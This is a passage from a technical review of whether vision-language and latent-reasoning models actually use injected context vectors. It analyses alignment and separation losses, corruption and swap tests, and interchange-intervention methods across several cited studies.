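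The comparison with the six older systems shows that an ordinary visual task can go through a latent path without much loss, but it isn't a fair test of different ways of reasoning. CVRR keeps a state for every word of the question, in a form that the pretrained layers above can already use, while the other systems have to pass the image through a few new vectors. CVRR's answers depend on what the path contains. On pairs of images that share a question, it scored 73.3% with its own final state, 50.0% with a state computed without an image, and 26.7% with the state from the other image.

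The model's written reasoning can also make latents redundant. *Mental Imagery That Matters* tested four systems that alternate blocks of latents with sentences of reasoning, on 100 examples each. The researchers recorded a normal run, then deleted, swapped or reordered either the latents or the sentences and measured the probability of the original answer. In most conditions, changing the sentences lowered that probability more than changing the latents did. This design understates the latents' effect because the model wrote the sentences with its latents intact, and the sentences may have preserved whatever the latents contributed.

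A second test disturbed the first block of latents in a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to alternate text and latents, then let the model regenerate everything after that block. This changed 15% to 17% of the answers but didn't lower accuracy. The model generated its answers without random sampling, so an undisturbed rerun would have changed none. The latents therefore affected some answers but didn't make them more accurate.

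Li, Chen and colleagues found much greater dependence on words than on latents. They trained a model to describe the helper image in sentences instead of generating latents, and it scored 85.9% on V\*. When another model rewrote the descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell to 22.5%. The two tests aren't equivalent, because a misleading sentence pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while replacing latents with a fixed vector only removes information.

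### Hiding the text in a cross-attention model

All the systems so far in this section place their latents inline. *DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion language model that uses cross-attention instead. In training, an encoder compresses a 1,024-token passage into 512 latent vectors. A pretrained decoder sees the same passage with a random share of its tokens hidden, and has to restore them. It reads the latents through added cross-attention layers that, like Flamingo's, start with no effect on the output.

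The latents describe the whole passage, so they repeat the visible words and add only what is hidden. Hiding more of the text makes the same context less redundant without changing the model. The team found that as more text was hidden, the cross-attention layers made larger additions to the decoder's hidden states, while the self-attention layers just before them made smaller ones. This fits the finding in an earlier section that translation models gained most from photographs when some of the words were missing.

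This measures only the size of the update, without intervening on it. Hiding words also changes the layers' queries, which could make the update grow even if it were the same for every passage. The decoder's accuracy shows that the latents' content matters at least when little text is visible, because the decoder can restore a passage reasonably well when almost everything is hidden and the latents are its only source for most of the content. Averaged over all levels of masking, it recovered 69.4% of the hidden tokens, compared with 45.2% for the model without latents.

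Lemercier and colleagues intervened on the latents only when generating from fully masked text. Adding more noise to the latents moved the output further from its original meaning, and texts decoded from the same latents resembled one another more than texts decoded from different ones. These experiments don't measure how much the latents' content matters when most of the words are visible. Swapping in another passage's latents at each level of masking would measure this. If redundancy causes bypass, the swap should do less damage as more words become visible.

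An earlier version of the decoder had the opposite problem. It attended to the text and the latents in a single attention step, much as an inline model does, and relied so heavily on the latents that it made poor use of the visible words. When two sources contain the same information, a model can underuse either one, and here the latents were probably easier to use.

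## Training losses meant to make a model use its context

Masking part of the input changes the training data so that the model needs the context. Developers can also leave the data unchanged and add a term to the loss. An alignment loss, like those in the previous section, controls what the latent vectors contain. A separation loss rewards the model for producing different outputs with matched and mismatched context, so it depends on how the model uses the vectors.

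### Making latents resemble a target

A typical alignment loss has the form

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(h, v)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $h$ is a latent vector, $v$ is its target, MSE is the mean squared difference between them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Some systems use cosine similarity instead of MSE.

The added term doesn't depend on any computation after $h$. If $h$ equals $v$, the term is zero even if the later layers multiply $h$ by zero. *Mental Imagery That Matters* makes this argument about a common two-stage recipe for latent visual reasoning. The second stage drops the alignment term and trains on text alone, so neither stage requires the answer to depend on the latents.

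In a cross-attention model with a separate encoder, the alignment term trains only the encoder. Its gradient for the gates and for $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ is zero, so it never changes the layers that read the context. In an inline model that generates its own latents, the same weights produce the latents and the answer, so alignment can change the answers even if the model doesn't read the latents.

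### Five variants and one correlation

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) tested whether better alignment improves answers. They trained five variants of LVR, one of the inline systems from the previous section, on the same 438,000 questions with $\lambda = 0.1$. The table gives each variant's cosine similarity between latents and targets, its accuracy on V\* in percent, and the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers corrupted the latents. They replaced the latents with zeros, added noise at three levels, or swapped in another example's latents.

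| Variant | Training | Similarity | V\* accuracy | Change when corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | standard | 0.555 | 70.2 | −2.6 to +1.6 |
| N-LVR | noise added to the input latents | 0.556 | 71.7 | −2.6 to −0.5 |
| D-LVR | no alignment term after step 1,500 of 2,500 | 0.464 | 69.6 | −1.1 to +2.1 |
| P-LVR-2 | latents for a wider region, then for the target region | 0.777 | 57.1 | −0.5 to +2.1 |
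| P-LVR-3 | the same, with an unsupervised stage in between | 0.769 | 57.1 | +2.1 to +4.2 |

Across the five variants, similarity and accuracy have a correlation of −0.94, but this comes from very little data. The two P-LVR variants have nearly the same similarity and accuracy, and among the other three the correlation is +0.73. The result is therefore a comparison between two groups, which differ in more than similarity. The P-LVR variants also generate their latents in several stages and with more steps, and any of these differences could explain the 13-point gap in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained each variant once. Their 95% interval for the correlation, −0.99 to −0.61, covers only chance variation in accuracy on 191 questions, not how the correlation might change with five other variants.

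D-LVR is a cleaner comparison because it differs from the standard version only in dropping the alignment term for the last 1,000 steps. Similarity fell from 0.555 to 0.464, and accuracy changed by about one question. The study therefore can't establish that alignment lowers accuracy.

The corruption results support a more modest conclusion, that alignment doesn't guarantee use. One model with well-aligned latents that it doesn't need is enough to show this, and both P-LVR variants are such models. No corruption lowered P-LVR-2's score by more than one question, and every corruption raised P-LVR-3's score. The largest change for any variant was 4.2 points, or eight questions. As in similar tests, the model still had access to the image, and these net changes could hide a larger number of changed answers.

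The paper's pair of diagnostics, called PRISM, consists of these corruption tests and a linear probe trained to predict the letter of the correct option from two hidden states. The probe was right 49% to 69% of the time from the state that produces the answer, but only 33% to 42% of the time from the latent that the model feeds back to itself. Always guessing "A" would score 37%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer forms after the latent. But a latent that showed the relevant region perfectly would still contain no option letter, so a low score doesn't mean that it lacks useful content. The probe's accuracy at the answer state has a 0.98 correlation with V\* accuracy across the five variants, but the correlation falls to 0.01 without the P-LVR pair.

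They suggest that the alignment loss affects accuracy through the weights that latents and answers share. This is plausible for an inline model, but measuring the effect would require a variant trained without the alignment loss from the start. In a cross-attention model with a separate encoder and a frozen language model, the loss can't affect accuracy this way.

### High similarity with no benefit

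A vector can also be close to its target and still be unusable. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map to translate hidden states from Pythia-160M, a small text-only model, into those of the larger Pythia-410M. Once scaled to a common length, the translated states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones. The researchers then added the translated states to the larger model's hidden states at one layer, or replaced those states with them, while the model answered 396 multi-step questions. This method differs from both inline injection and cross-attention.

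| Change to the larger model's hidden states | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| Its own states put back | 8.8 |
| Small amount of translated state added | 9.3 |
| Replaced by translated states | 0.3 |
| Replaced by translated states of the right length | 0.8 |
| Replaced by translated states from another question | 0.6 |

Adding translated states produced a small gain, but the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to +1.3 points, so it could be chance. Replacing the states destroyed performance. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. Even with a cosine of 0.97, a vector is about 13 degrees off target. That error is nearly a quarter as long as the vector itself and may disrupt the later layers.

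The experiment is weaker evidence about whether such states could convey useful information. The larger model already had the whole prompt, so what a smaller model computed from the same prompt had little to add. Written notes from the smaller model didn't help either (8.3%), so the study had no positive control. Zhang and Xin also didn't train the larger model to use the translated states. Cross-attention layers do learn to use their context, so context vectors don't have to resemble the model's own hidden states.

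Alignment can be a useful first step when later training depends on the output. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to turn one model's cache into another's. The adapter first learned to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed, then learned from the receiver's answers. In some of the later examples, the receiver got the question only through the cache. They tested six pairs of Qwen3 models on six benchmarks in that condition, and the adapted caches beat both written messages and an earlier cache-sharing method in 33 of 36 cases. The receiver must have used the cache in these tests, because it had no other access to the question.

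The receiver needed much less of the cache when it could read the question. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B communicated with a copy of itself. With the question visible, keeping 10 of the cache's 288 parts gave 88.3% accuracy on grade-school maths, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts.

### Rewarding a difference in the output

Interlat, the system that passes hidden states between agents, uses a separation loss. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one language model wrote a plan for a household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A second model had to carry out the task using the plan's hidden states instead of its words. A small adapter transforms these states before the second model reads them inline.

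During training, the receiver processes the same text twice, once with the right message $H$ and once with a message $\tilde H$ from another task. The separation loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid C_t, H),\; p(\cdot \mid C_t, \tilde H)\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of positions in the correct response and $C_t$ is the text before position $t$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

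$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no outcome in common. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the right X-ray and 10% with another patient's, the divergence is 0.37.

The loss has no gradient when the two outputs are identical, because JS is then at its minimum. For a small difference, JS is approximately $\tfrac18\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2/m_i$, so halving the difference halves the gradient. The gates of a Flamingo-type model start at zero, which makes the two outputs identical, so a separation loss can't begin to open them. The ordinary task loss has to open them first.

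Du and colleagues report that the separation loss stayed near 0.69 for about 2,000 steps and then dropped sharply. They take the plateau as a sign that the receiver wasn't yet distinguishing right messages from wrong ones. But the printed formula ranges from 0 for no separation to −0.69 for complete separation, so the loss can't be positive. The graph may show $\ln 2 - \mathrm{JS}$, which would start at 0.69 and fall as the outputs separated. If it shows JS instead, the drop would mean that the outputs became more alike. The curve is therefore poor evidence of when, or whether, the model learned to use the messages.

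A separation loss doesn't specify how the outputs should differ. A model can lower it by giving probability to odd words, or by giving a worse answer when the message is wrong. If two X-rays support the same answer, the loss penalises the model for correctly giving that answer both times. The choice of donors therefore matters in training as well as in testing.

Interlat's plan-alignment term limits the harm from rewarding separation by pulling the receiver's output with the right message towards the output that the written plan produces. It combines a KL term on the probabilities with a cosine term on the logits, so it depends on the output, unlike an alignment loss on the vectors. However, it applies only to the run with the right message, so the receiver can still increase separation by doing worse with a wrong one.

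*Mental Imagery That Matters* proposes AnchorSim, a training method for inline visual latents, to close this loophole. AnchorSim rewards a larger JS divergence between the model's outputs with and without the latents masked. It passes no gradient through the masked run, which removes the direct incentive to make that run worse. A second term pulls the unmasked output towards that of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the correct answer.

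### What Interlat's controls show

The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that Interlat's receiver completed when given different messages. "Seen" and "unseen" are the benchmark's two test sets. The last row shows results for a separate model trained without messages.

| Message | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B, seen | 0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right task | 70.48 | 65.42 | 61.19 | 57.46 |
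| Another task | 61.43 | 61.94 | 53.57 | 47.01 |
| None | 62.14 | 62.19 | 50.48 | 44.03 |
| White noise | 61.90 | 61.19 | 57.38 | 57.21 |
| Noise with the message's mean and covariance | 65.71 | 64.93 | 44.52 | 34.33 |
| None, separate model | 65.71 | 62.69 | 57.14 | 50.25 |

On seen tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scores about nine points higher with the right message than with a message from another task. It scores no better with another task's message than with none, so the benefit seems to come from the message's content rather than its presence. On unseen tasks the right message's advantage is only 3.5 points, about one standard error if the attempts are independent.

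The accuracy lost by removing messages also overstates how much they help. Without a message, the 7B receiver completes 62.14% of seen tasks, 8.3 points less than with one. The model that never had messages completes 65.71%, so 3.6 of those points come from the receiver having learned to depend on messages, and only 4.8 are a gain over that model.

The results for the 0.5B model on unseen tasks are harder to explain. The model scored 57.21% with white noise and 57.46% with the right message, but more than ten points lower with another task's message. The unseen set has 134 tasks and the scores average three runs, so the gap between noise and the right message is one attempt in 402. The paper doesn't make clear whether the noise replaced the message or was added to it. If it replaced the message, the message's content contributed nothing measurable on these tasks, and a realistic wrong message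 was harmful, which is what the separation loss rewards. If it was added, the result shows only that the receiver tolerates noise.

On unseen tasks, the 7B model scored within half a point as high with noise that matched the message's statistics as it did with the right message. But the noise's mean came from the message and may identify the task. When the noise had the same covariance but a mean of zero, the score fell to 61.94%, the same as with another task's message.

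Removing the separation loss lowered the 7B model's score on seen tasks to 58.81%, and removing the plan-alignment term lowered it to 56.90%, so both terms evidently help. But the ablation measured only success and the number of steps, so it doesn't show whether the model trained without the separation loss ignored its messages, as Du and colleagues suppose.

### Losses that alter the image or molecule

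Some methods corrupt part of the real context instead of exchanging it for another. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAPO, which trains inline vision-language models by reinforcement learning. PAPO rewards correct answers and a large KL divergence between the model's output distributions with the original image and with 60% of the image masked. Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

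KL divergence has no upper limit, and models learned to exploit this. Doubling the term's weight from its best value made a 3-billion-parameter model collapse, with average accuracy falling to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without the term. After collapse, a 7-billion-parameter model inserted irrelevant words into its reasoning. Also penalizing the randomness of both outputs prevented collapse at moderate weights. Masking the entire image worked less well and led to faster collapse. Wang and colleagues argue that an all-black image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content, because the model can produce different outputs just by distinguishing a picture from a black square.

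A preference loss is more specific, because it concerns the correct answer and not just any difference. *mDPO* (2024) trained on pairs in which the question and the answer were the same and only the image differed. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mol-LLM*, applied the idea to molecules. Their model receives each molecule both as text and as a graph of atoms and bonds. A small network reads the graph by cross-attention and passes 32 vectors to the language model inline. After standard training, swapping in a random molecule's graph barely affected the model, while swapping the text did much more damage. They then added the loss

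$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log p(y \mid g) - \log p(y \mid g') - \gamma\big)\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $|y|$ its length, $g$ the real graph and $g'$ an altered one, for example with a functional group removed. The logistic function $\sigma$ makes the loss small when the real graph gives the correct answer a much higher probability, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set its steepness and the required margin. Unlike a JS or KL term, this loss generally has a gradient even when both graphs produce the same output, so in a gated cross-attention model it could help to open a closed gate.

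After this training, the model usually preferred the real graph on reaction-prediction tasks, which it could hardly do before. Compared with a text-only version, it predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat with less error (0.80 instead of 1.18), but it described molecules less well. The model may also have learned to notice when the graph contradicts the text, which would lower the loss without the graph contributing to the answer.

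### A test on a cross-attention model

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models, including the cross-attention model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, with TIDE, a method that penalises unsupported answers. The training pairs each question with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The model has to answer when it sees the question's own image and decline in the other three cases. Before this stage, they trained the projector between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with images.

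On 1,000 new questions, Llama's rate of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images fell from 70.6% before training to 12.2% after, while its accuracy with the right images rose from 48.7% to 52.0%. A model that ignored the image would respond the same way to all four versions of a question, so the trained model's output must depend on the image. But to decline, the model only has to check that the image fits the question, and the small change in accuracy is weak evidence that Llama reads suitable images any better. The team also tested the inline Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test visual dependence. Its accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

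The group also derived a contrast loss that a model can't minimize by ignoring the image, provided the image is informative. The loss compares the correct answer's probability across $K$ images, and a model that ignores them has a loss of at least $\ln K$. Training on this loss left the rate of unsupported answers near its original level. It trains the model to rank images by how well they support an answer, but not what to say when none of them does. A model could depend heavily on informative images and still invent an answer for a blank one, so the rate of unsupported answers isn't a direct measure of context use.

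### Why a loss cannot be its own test

A large change after a swap is evidence of use when nothing has specifically taught the model to react to swaps, but a separation loss does teach this. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of questions about X-rays from the text alone. It could learn to check whether the X-ray and the question belong together, answer from the text if they do, and write nonsense if they don't. Its accuracy would be 60% with the right X-ray and about 0% after a swap, and its separation loss would be close to the minimum, even though no finding in the X-ray would ever affect which answer it gave.

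TIDE's ablations show that a model can learn the intervention it trains on too narrowly. The table gives the percentage of unsupported answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions, each paired with three unsuitable images.

| Training images | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Right and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
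| Right and wrong, same domain | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 |

After training with blank images, the model still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong images as if they were the right ones, even though it would appear completely successful in a test with blank images. Training on wrong images also didn't solve the problem with blank ones.

The same concern applies to the tests of Interlat and Mol-LLM. Interlat took its wrong messages from other tasks, both in training and in the control that lowered the 7B model's score by nine points. Mol-LLM's preference test used the same kind of graph pairs as its training loss. These results show that training achieved its objective, including on new examples, but they do not show that the model uses the context in any other situation. TIDE's test on MMStar provides stronger evidence because that benchmark's wrong images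 were constructed differently. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, although the test again used blank and mismatched images.

A held-out intervention changes the context in a way that training never did. If a cross-attention model was trained with X-rays from random patients, the test could swap pairs of X-rays that both fit the question but differ in one finding, and measure the donor-following rate. A model that only detects whether the X-ray fits the question would give the same answer for both, whereas one that uses the finding would change its answer. The test should include new patients, and the experimenter shouldn't use its results to choose the weight of the loss or when to stop training. Comparing the model with a second one trained on the same data without the added loss term would show what that term contributed.

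AnchorSim's evaluation comes closest to this. Its training masks the latents, and its tests also swap them with another example's or shuffle their order. When the model regenerated everything after the disturbance, 29% to 37% of its answers changed, about twice as many as for the version without this training. Its accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points from 60%. The added dependence on the latents therefore extends to disturbances that the training didn't include.

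The tests counted all changed answers, whether or not they matched the donor's, so the model may have become more sensitive to any unusual latent. A second test, which held the later reasoning fixed, gives some reason to suspect this. Swapping the latents lowered the log-probability of the original answer by nearly the same amount across examples, as a general disturbance would.

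## Whether dependence on the context shows reasoning with it

A model can follow its context in every swap test and still do very little with it. Take a driving assistant whose context encodes a street scene, including the distances to a cyclist and a van, and ask it which of the two is nearer. Someone might make any of four claims about its answer, each needing stronger evidence than the one before:

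1. The answer depends on the presence of the context. Without it the model does worse, although any scene might do.
2. The answer depends on the content of the context, so another scene can lead to another answer.
3. The answer depends on the relevant variable. Changing a distance, and nothing else, can change the answer.
4. The answer depends on a computation that combines the relevant variables, here a comparison of the two distances.

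A high donor-following rate supports the claim about content but doesn't show that the model reasons with that content, because a model can follow its donors by copying a label. If the encoder was trained to warn drivers about the nearest object, its vectors may already contain something like "cyclist nearest", which the language model only has to repeat. The messages about science questions in an earlier section may have worked this way, since the sender could have passed on the option it chose.

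A shortcut has the same effect. Nearer objects tend to appear lower in a picture, so a model that reads only their vertical position will agree with most donors. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example using image classifiers with no language model attached. In the pictures of handwritten digits, the hue of the ink tracked the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures, but when the researchers edited single digits, the outputs disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time, as often as labels based on hue did. More unedited test pictures would never have revealed this, because hue and shape always agreed in them.

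Judgments of distance are prone to such shortcuts. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies false alarms by vision-language models that look for dangers on building sites. The test uses 355 pairs of images, with a worker near an excavator in one and far from it in the other, and measures how much the model's output differs within each pair. As the title indicates, the usual association between the objects can outweigh what the image shows about how far apart they are. These models receive image vectors inline rather than through cross-attention, but a cross-attention model could learn the same association from the same data.

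### Predicting each answer in advance

To test for a computation, the experimenter first writes down the algorithm that the model might be following. For the street scene, the algorithm compares the cyclist's distance $d_c$ with the van's distance $d_v$ and answers "cyclist" if $d_c < d_v$ and "van" otherwise.

An interchange intervention then makes the same change to the algorithm and to the network. In the algorithm, the experimenter sets one variable to its value in a donor example and works out the answer. In the network, the experimenter copies in the donor activations that are supposed to hold that variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is an early statement of the method, which differs from ordinary activation patching mainly in using the algorithm to predict the network's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two answers match,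 and *PLOT* (2026) defines it over pairs of base and donor inputs. If the answers match for every pair and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions as the network does.

The predicted answer can differ from the answers in both original runs. Suppose the cyclist is 3 m away and the van 5 m away in the first scene, and they are 6 m and 9 m away in the donor scene. The cyclist is nearer in both, so the right answer is "cyclist" each time. Copying only the cyclist's distance into the first scene puts the cyclist at 6 m and the van at 5 m, so the algorithm predicts "van". A model that copied a label from either scene would still answer "cyclist".

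*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses such predictions to find which internal states of a robot's control model determine the object the robot picks and which determine where it reaches. In one comparison, the two objects trade places and the instruction names the other object, so the correct object changes but the target location doesn't. In another, the object stays the same and the location changes. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of results across three comparisons, which were run on 156 ordered pairs. The design doesn't depend on how the image enters the model, so it would suit cross-attention too.

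### Two distances

The table shows what three models would answer after different changes to the scene with the cyclist at 3 m and the van at 5 m. The first compares the two distances. The second reads only the cyclist's distance and answers "cyclist" if it is under 5 m. The third copies a stored label, which the experimenter does not update when changing the distances.

| Change | Compares both | Reads only the cyclist's distance | Copies the label |
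|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist to 4 m | cyclist | cyclist | cyclist |
| Cyclist to 6 m | van | van | cyclist |
| Van to 8 m | cyclist | cyclist | cyclist |
| Van to 2 m | van | cyclist | cyclist |
| Both 4 m further away | cyclist | van | cyclist |

The model that reads one distance gives the right answer after three of the five changes. It would also answer 75% of ordinary questions correctly if both distances were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10 m. Its interchange accuracy would be 75% too, whichever distance the experimenter exchanges, because every exchange produces another random pair of distances. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy is a global average, which doesn't show how the failures are distributed over the inputs.

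Sorting the changes by whether they reverse the order of the distances is far more informative. Under the same assumptions, the models would change their answers this often:

| Distance changed | Order of the distances | Compares both | Reads only the cyclist's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's | reverses | 100% | 75% |
| Cyclist's | stays the same | 0% | 37.5% |
| Van's | reverses | 100% | 0% |
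| Van's | stays the same | 0% | 0% |

If an experimenter moved only the cyclist, and only far enough to reverse the order, 75% of the answers would change. The experimenter might well conclude that the model was comparing distances, though somewhat unreliably. Moving the van would show that the model does not compare distances.

Changing one distance in the context vectors is difficult because the encoder may not store it in the object's own vectors. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), exchanging the visual tokens of two coloured squares didn't reliably change a model's answer about which square was on the left, but exchanging them together with the background strips around them did. The vision encoder had spread information about the squares' order across the background tokens. An encoder that feeds cross-attention layers could do the same,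 so if replacing only the cyclist's vectors has no effect, the distance might be stored elsewhere.

The alternative is to edit the scene and encode it again. This changes the distance wherever it is stored, but the encoder can also update any label, so the label-copying model would pass every test in the first table. Editing the scene tests the encoder and language model together. To test the language model alone, the experimenter has to change the distances in the vectors without changing the label.

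Even a model that passes may be doing very little computation with the context. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the network's input. Suppose the context stores each distance along its own direction. Then $d_v - d_c$ is a linear function of the context, and a single value matrix in a cross-attention layer could compute it. The model would be combining the two variables only by subtraction. Whether the cyclist and the van are on the same side of the road is a harder question. If the context stores each side as +1 or −1, no linear function gives the answer, so the network has to compute a nonlinear one.

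### Steps inside a model's own latents

Tasks with several steps allow a stricter test, because the experimenter can look for each intermediate result. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* does this for CODI, a method that trains a model to generate latent vectors in place of written reasoning. The model reads these vectors inline. It gets a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to compute

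$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the list 7, 3, 4, the intermediate result is $s_2 = 22$ and the answer is $s_3 = 39$, the remainder when 89 is divided by 50.

The researchers changed one input number, which made the answer wrong, and then replaced the hidden state at one position with the one from the unchanged run. The table shows how often this restored the right answer in a small three-layer model, at the layers where it worked best.

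| Number changed | Position of the copied state | Right answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | marker that opens the latents | 100% |
| $x_2$ | first latent | about 80% |
| $x_2$ | second latent | about 70% |
| $x_2$ | later latents | 0% |
| $x_3$ | any latent | 0% |
| $x_3$ | marker before the answer | 100% |

The effect of $x_2$ goes through the early latents, while $x_3$ reaches the answer by a separate, more direct route. The model combines them just before it answers. Blocking the answer marker's access to the latents and their two markers cut accuracy to 3.8%. The researchers could also decode $s_2$ from all six latents, but restoring a later one had no effect, possibly because the answer marker could still read the wrong value from the earlier ones.

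They also swapped in states from a donor with the same $x_3$ and a different $s_2$. These swaps changed the prediction mainly at the marker that opens the latents and at the first two latents. The swaps alone wouldn't show that the model used $s_2$ as an intermediate result, because a donor with the same $x_3$ has a finished answer that matches the algorithm's prediction for the swap. A donor with a different $x_3$ would show whether the latents held an intermediate result or a finished answer. The patching results are evidence against a finished answer, however, since latents that contained one should have restored the right output after a change to $x_3$. This is good evidence that the model computes in two steps.

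With three multiplications, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, even with 31, the researchers could find only the last one or two. When they replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy fell and they could not read any late intermediate result.

The researchers explain this by how much the model needs to remember about earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most information about earlier steps is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and therefore merge some states. The chance that three multipliers in a row keep all states distinct is only about 7%, so a model can often do well by tracking just the end of the list. With a prime modulus, every step keeps all states distinct. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the researchers directly controlled how many steps lost information.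 The explanation is convincing for this small model, but failing to decode a step is weaker evidence than a failed intervention, because the model may store the step in a form that the decoder can't read.

The method applies to injected context better than the findings do. CODI generates its latents from the prompt, so they are a natural place for intermediate results. In pure cross-attention, the context vectors stay fixed, so any intermediate result that the language model computes has to appear in the hidden states of the text. The experimenter should look for it at the question's words and just before the answer. The model could still combine the numbers late, taking one from the context and the other from the text. Pairing a donor context with a different number in the text would test for this, since the right prediction then matches neither original answer.

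### Responsiveness over the course of training

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* tests whether edits to the input change the model's answer as predicted in advance, and repeats the test throughout training. Each problem in the task, ProsQA, describes a network of one-way links in words, and the model must choose which of two places can be reached from a starting point. The researchers created 405 pairs of problems by making a small edit to the links that reversed the right answer, and confirmed each reversal with a search algorithm. Counterfactual responsiveness is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer after the edit.

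At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning had a responsiveness of 72.5%. COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written steps with inline latents during training, had the highest accuracy of the models compared but a responsiveness of 16.6%. Responsiveness was 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model trained to answer directly.

The COCONUT model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% between epochs 11 and 20, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Near the end of training, it was right 97% of the time after edits that preserved the answer and 21% of the time after edits that reversed it, so editing the description didn't by itself cause the errors. The model must have used something in the description to get 90% of two-way questions right, but it apparently relied on content that the edits left in place rather than on the path that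 determines the answer.

The model lost responsiveness when latents replaced the last written steps. Delaying that change by six epochs also delayed the loss by six epochs. In a shortened version of the training, teaching each latent to predict the first token of the concept reached by the replaced step raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% without reducing accuracy. Both values are still far below the responsiveness of the model that wrote out its steps. The researchers also warn that high responsiveness might come from another shortcut, so it is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model follows the path.

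Dependence on the latents themselves followed a similar course on ProsQA, where replacing them with noise changed fewer and fewer answers. The effect of replacing the latents also fell during training on school maths problems with two answer options, but it rose in a separately trained model that had to produce the number itself. A multiple-choice test could therefore be misleading about how a model uses its latents in open-ended tasks, although the two models also differed in their training data.

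These percentages don't apply to cross-attention, because the description was in the prompt and the model could recompute everything in the latents. Verified edits work equally well on a scene or graph that reaches the model only through context vectors, and are also worth repeating there at several checkpoints. A model whose gates start closed doesn't respond to its context at first, so the experimenter can see whether responsiveness rises with accuracy or a shortcut explains the early gains.

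### One algorithm or one description that fits

Suppose a network passes every interchange test for an algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether this identifies the algorithm that the network follows.

The dispute arises because a variable rarely occupies a separate set of neurons. Researchers usually train an alignment map, which transforms the hidden state so that the variable gets its own coordinates, and then exchange those coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs give different hidden states. A sufficiently powerful map can then distinguish the inputs and perform the computation attributed to the network. In one experiment, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language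 models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Restricting the map helps but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 159 perfect matches between groups of neurons and the steps of two candidate algorithms, with some matches for each algorithm. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, so a large model trained on many tasks might be less ambiguous, but nobody has shown this.

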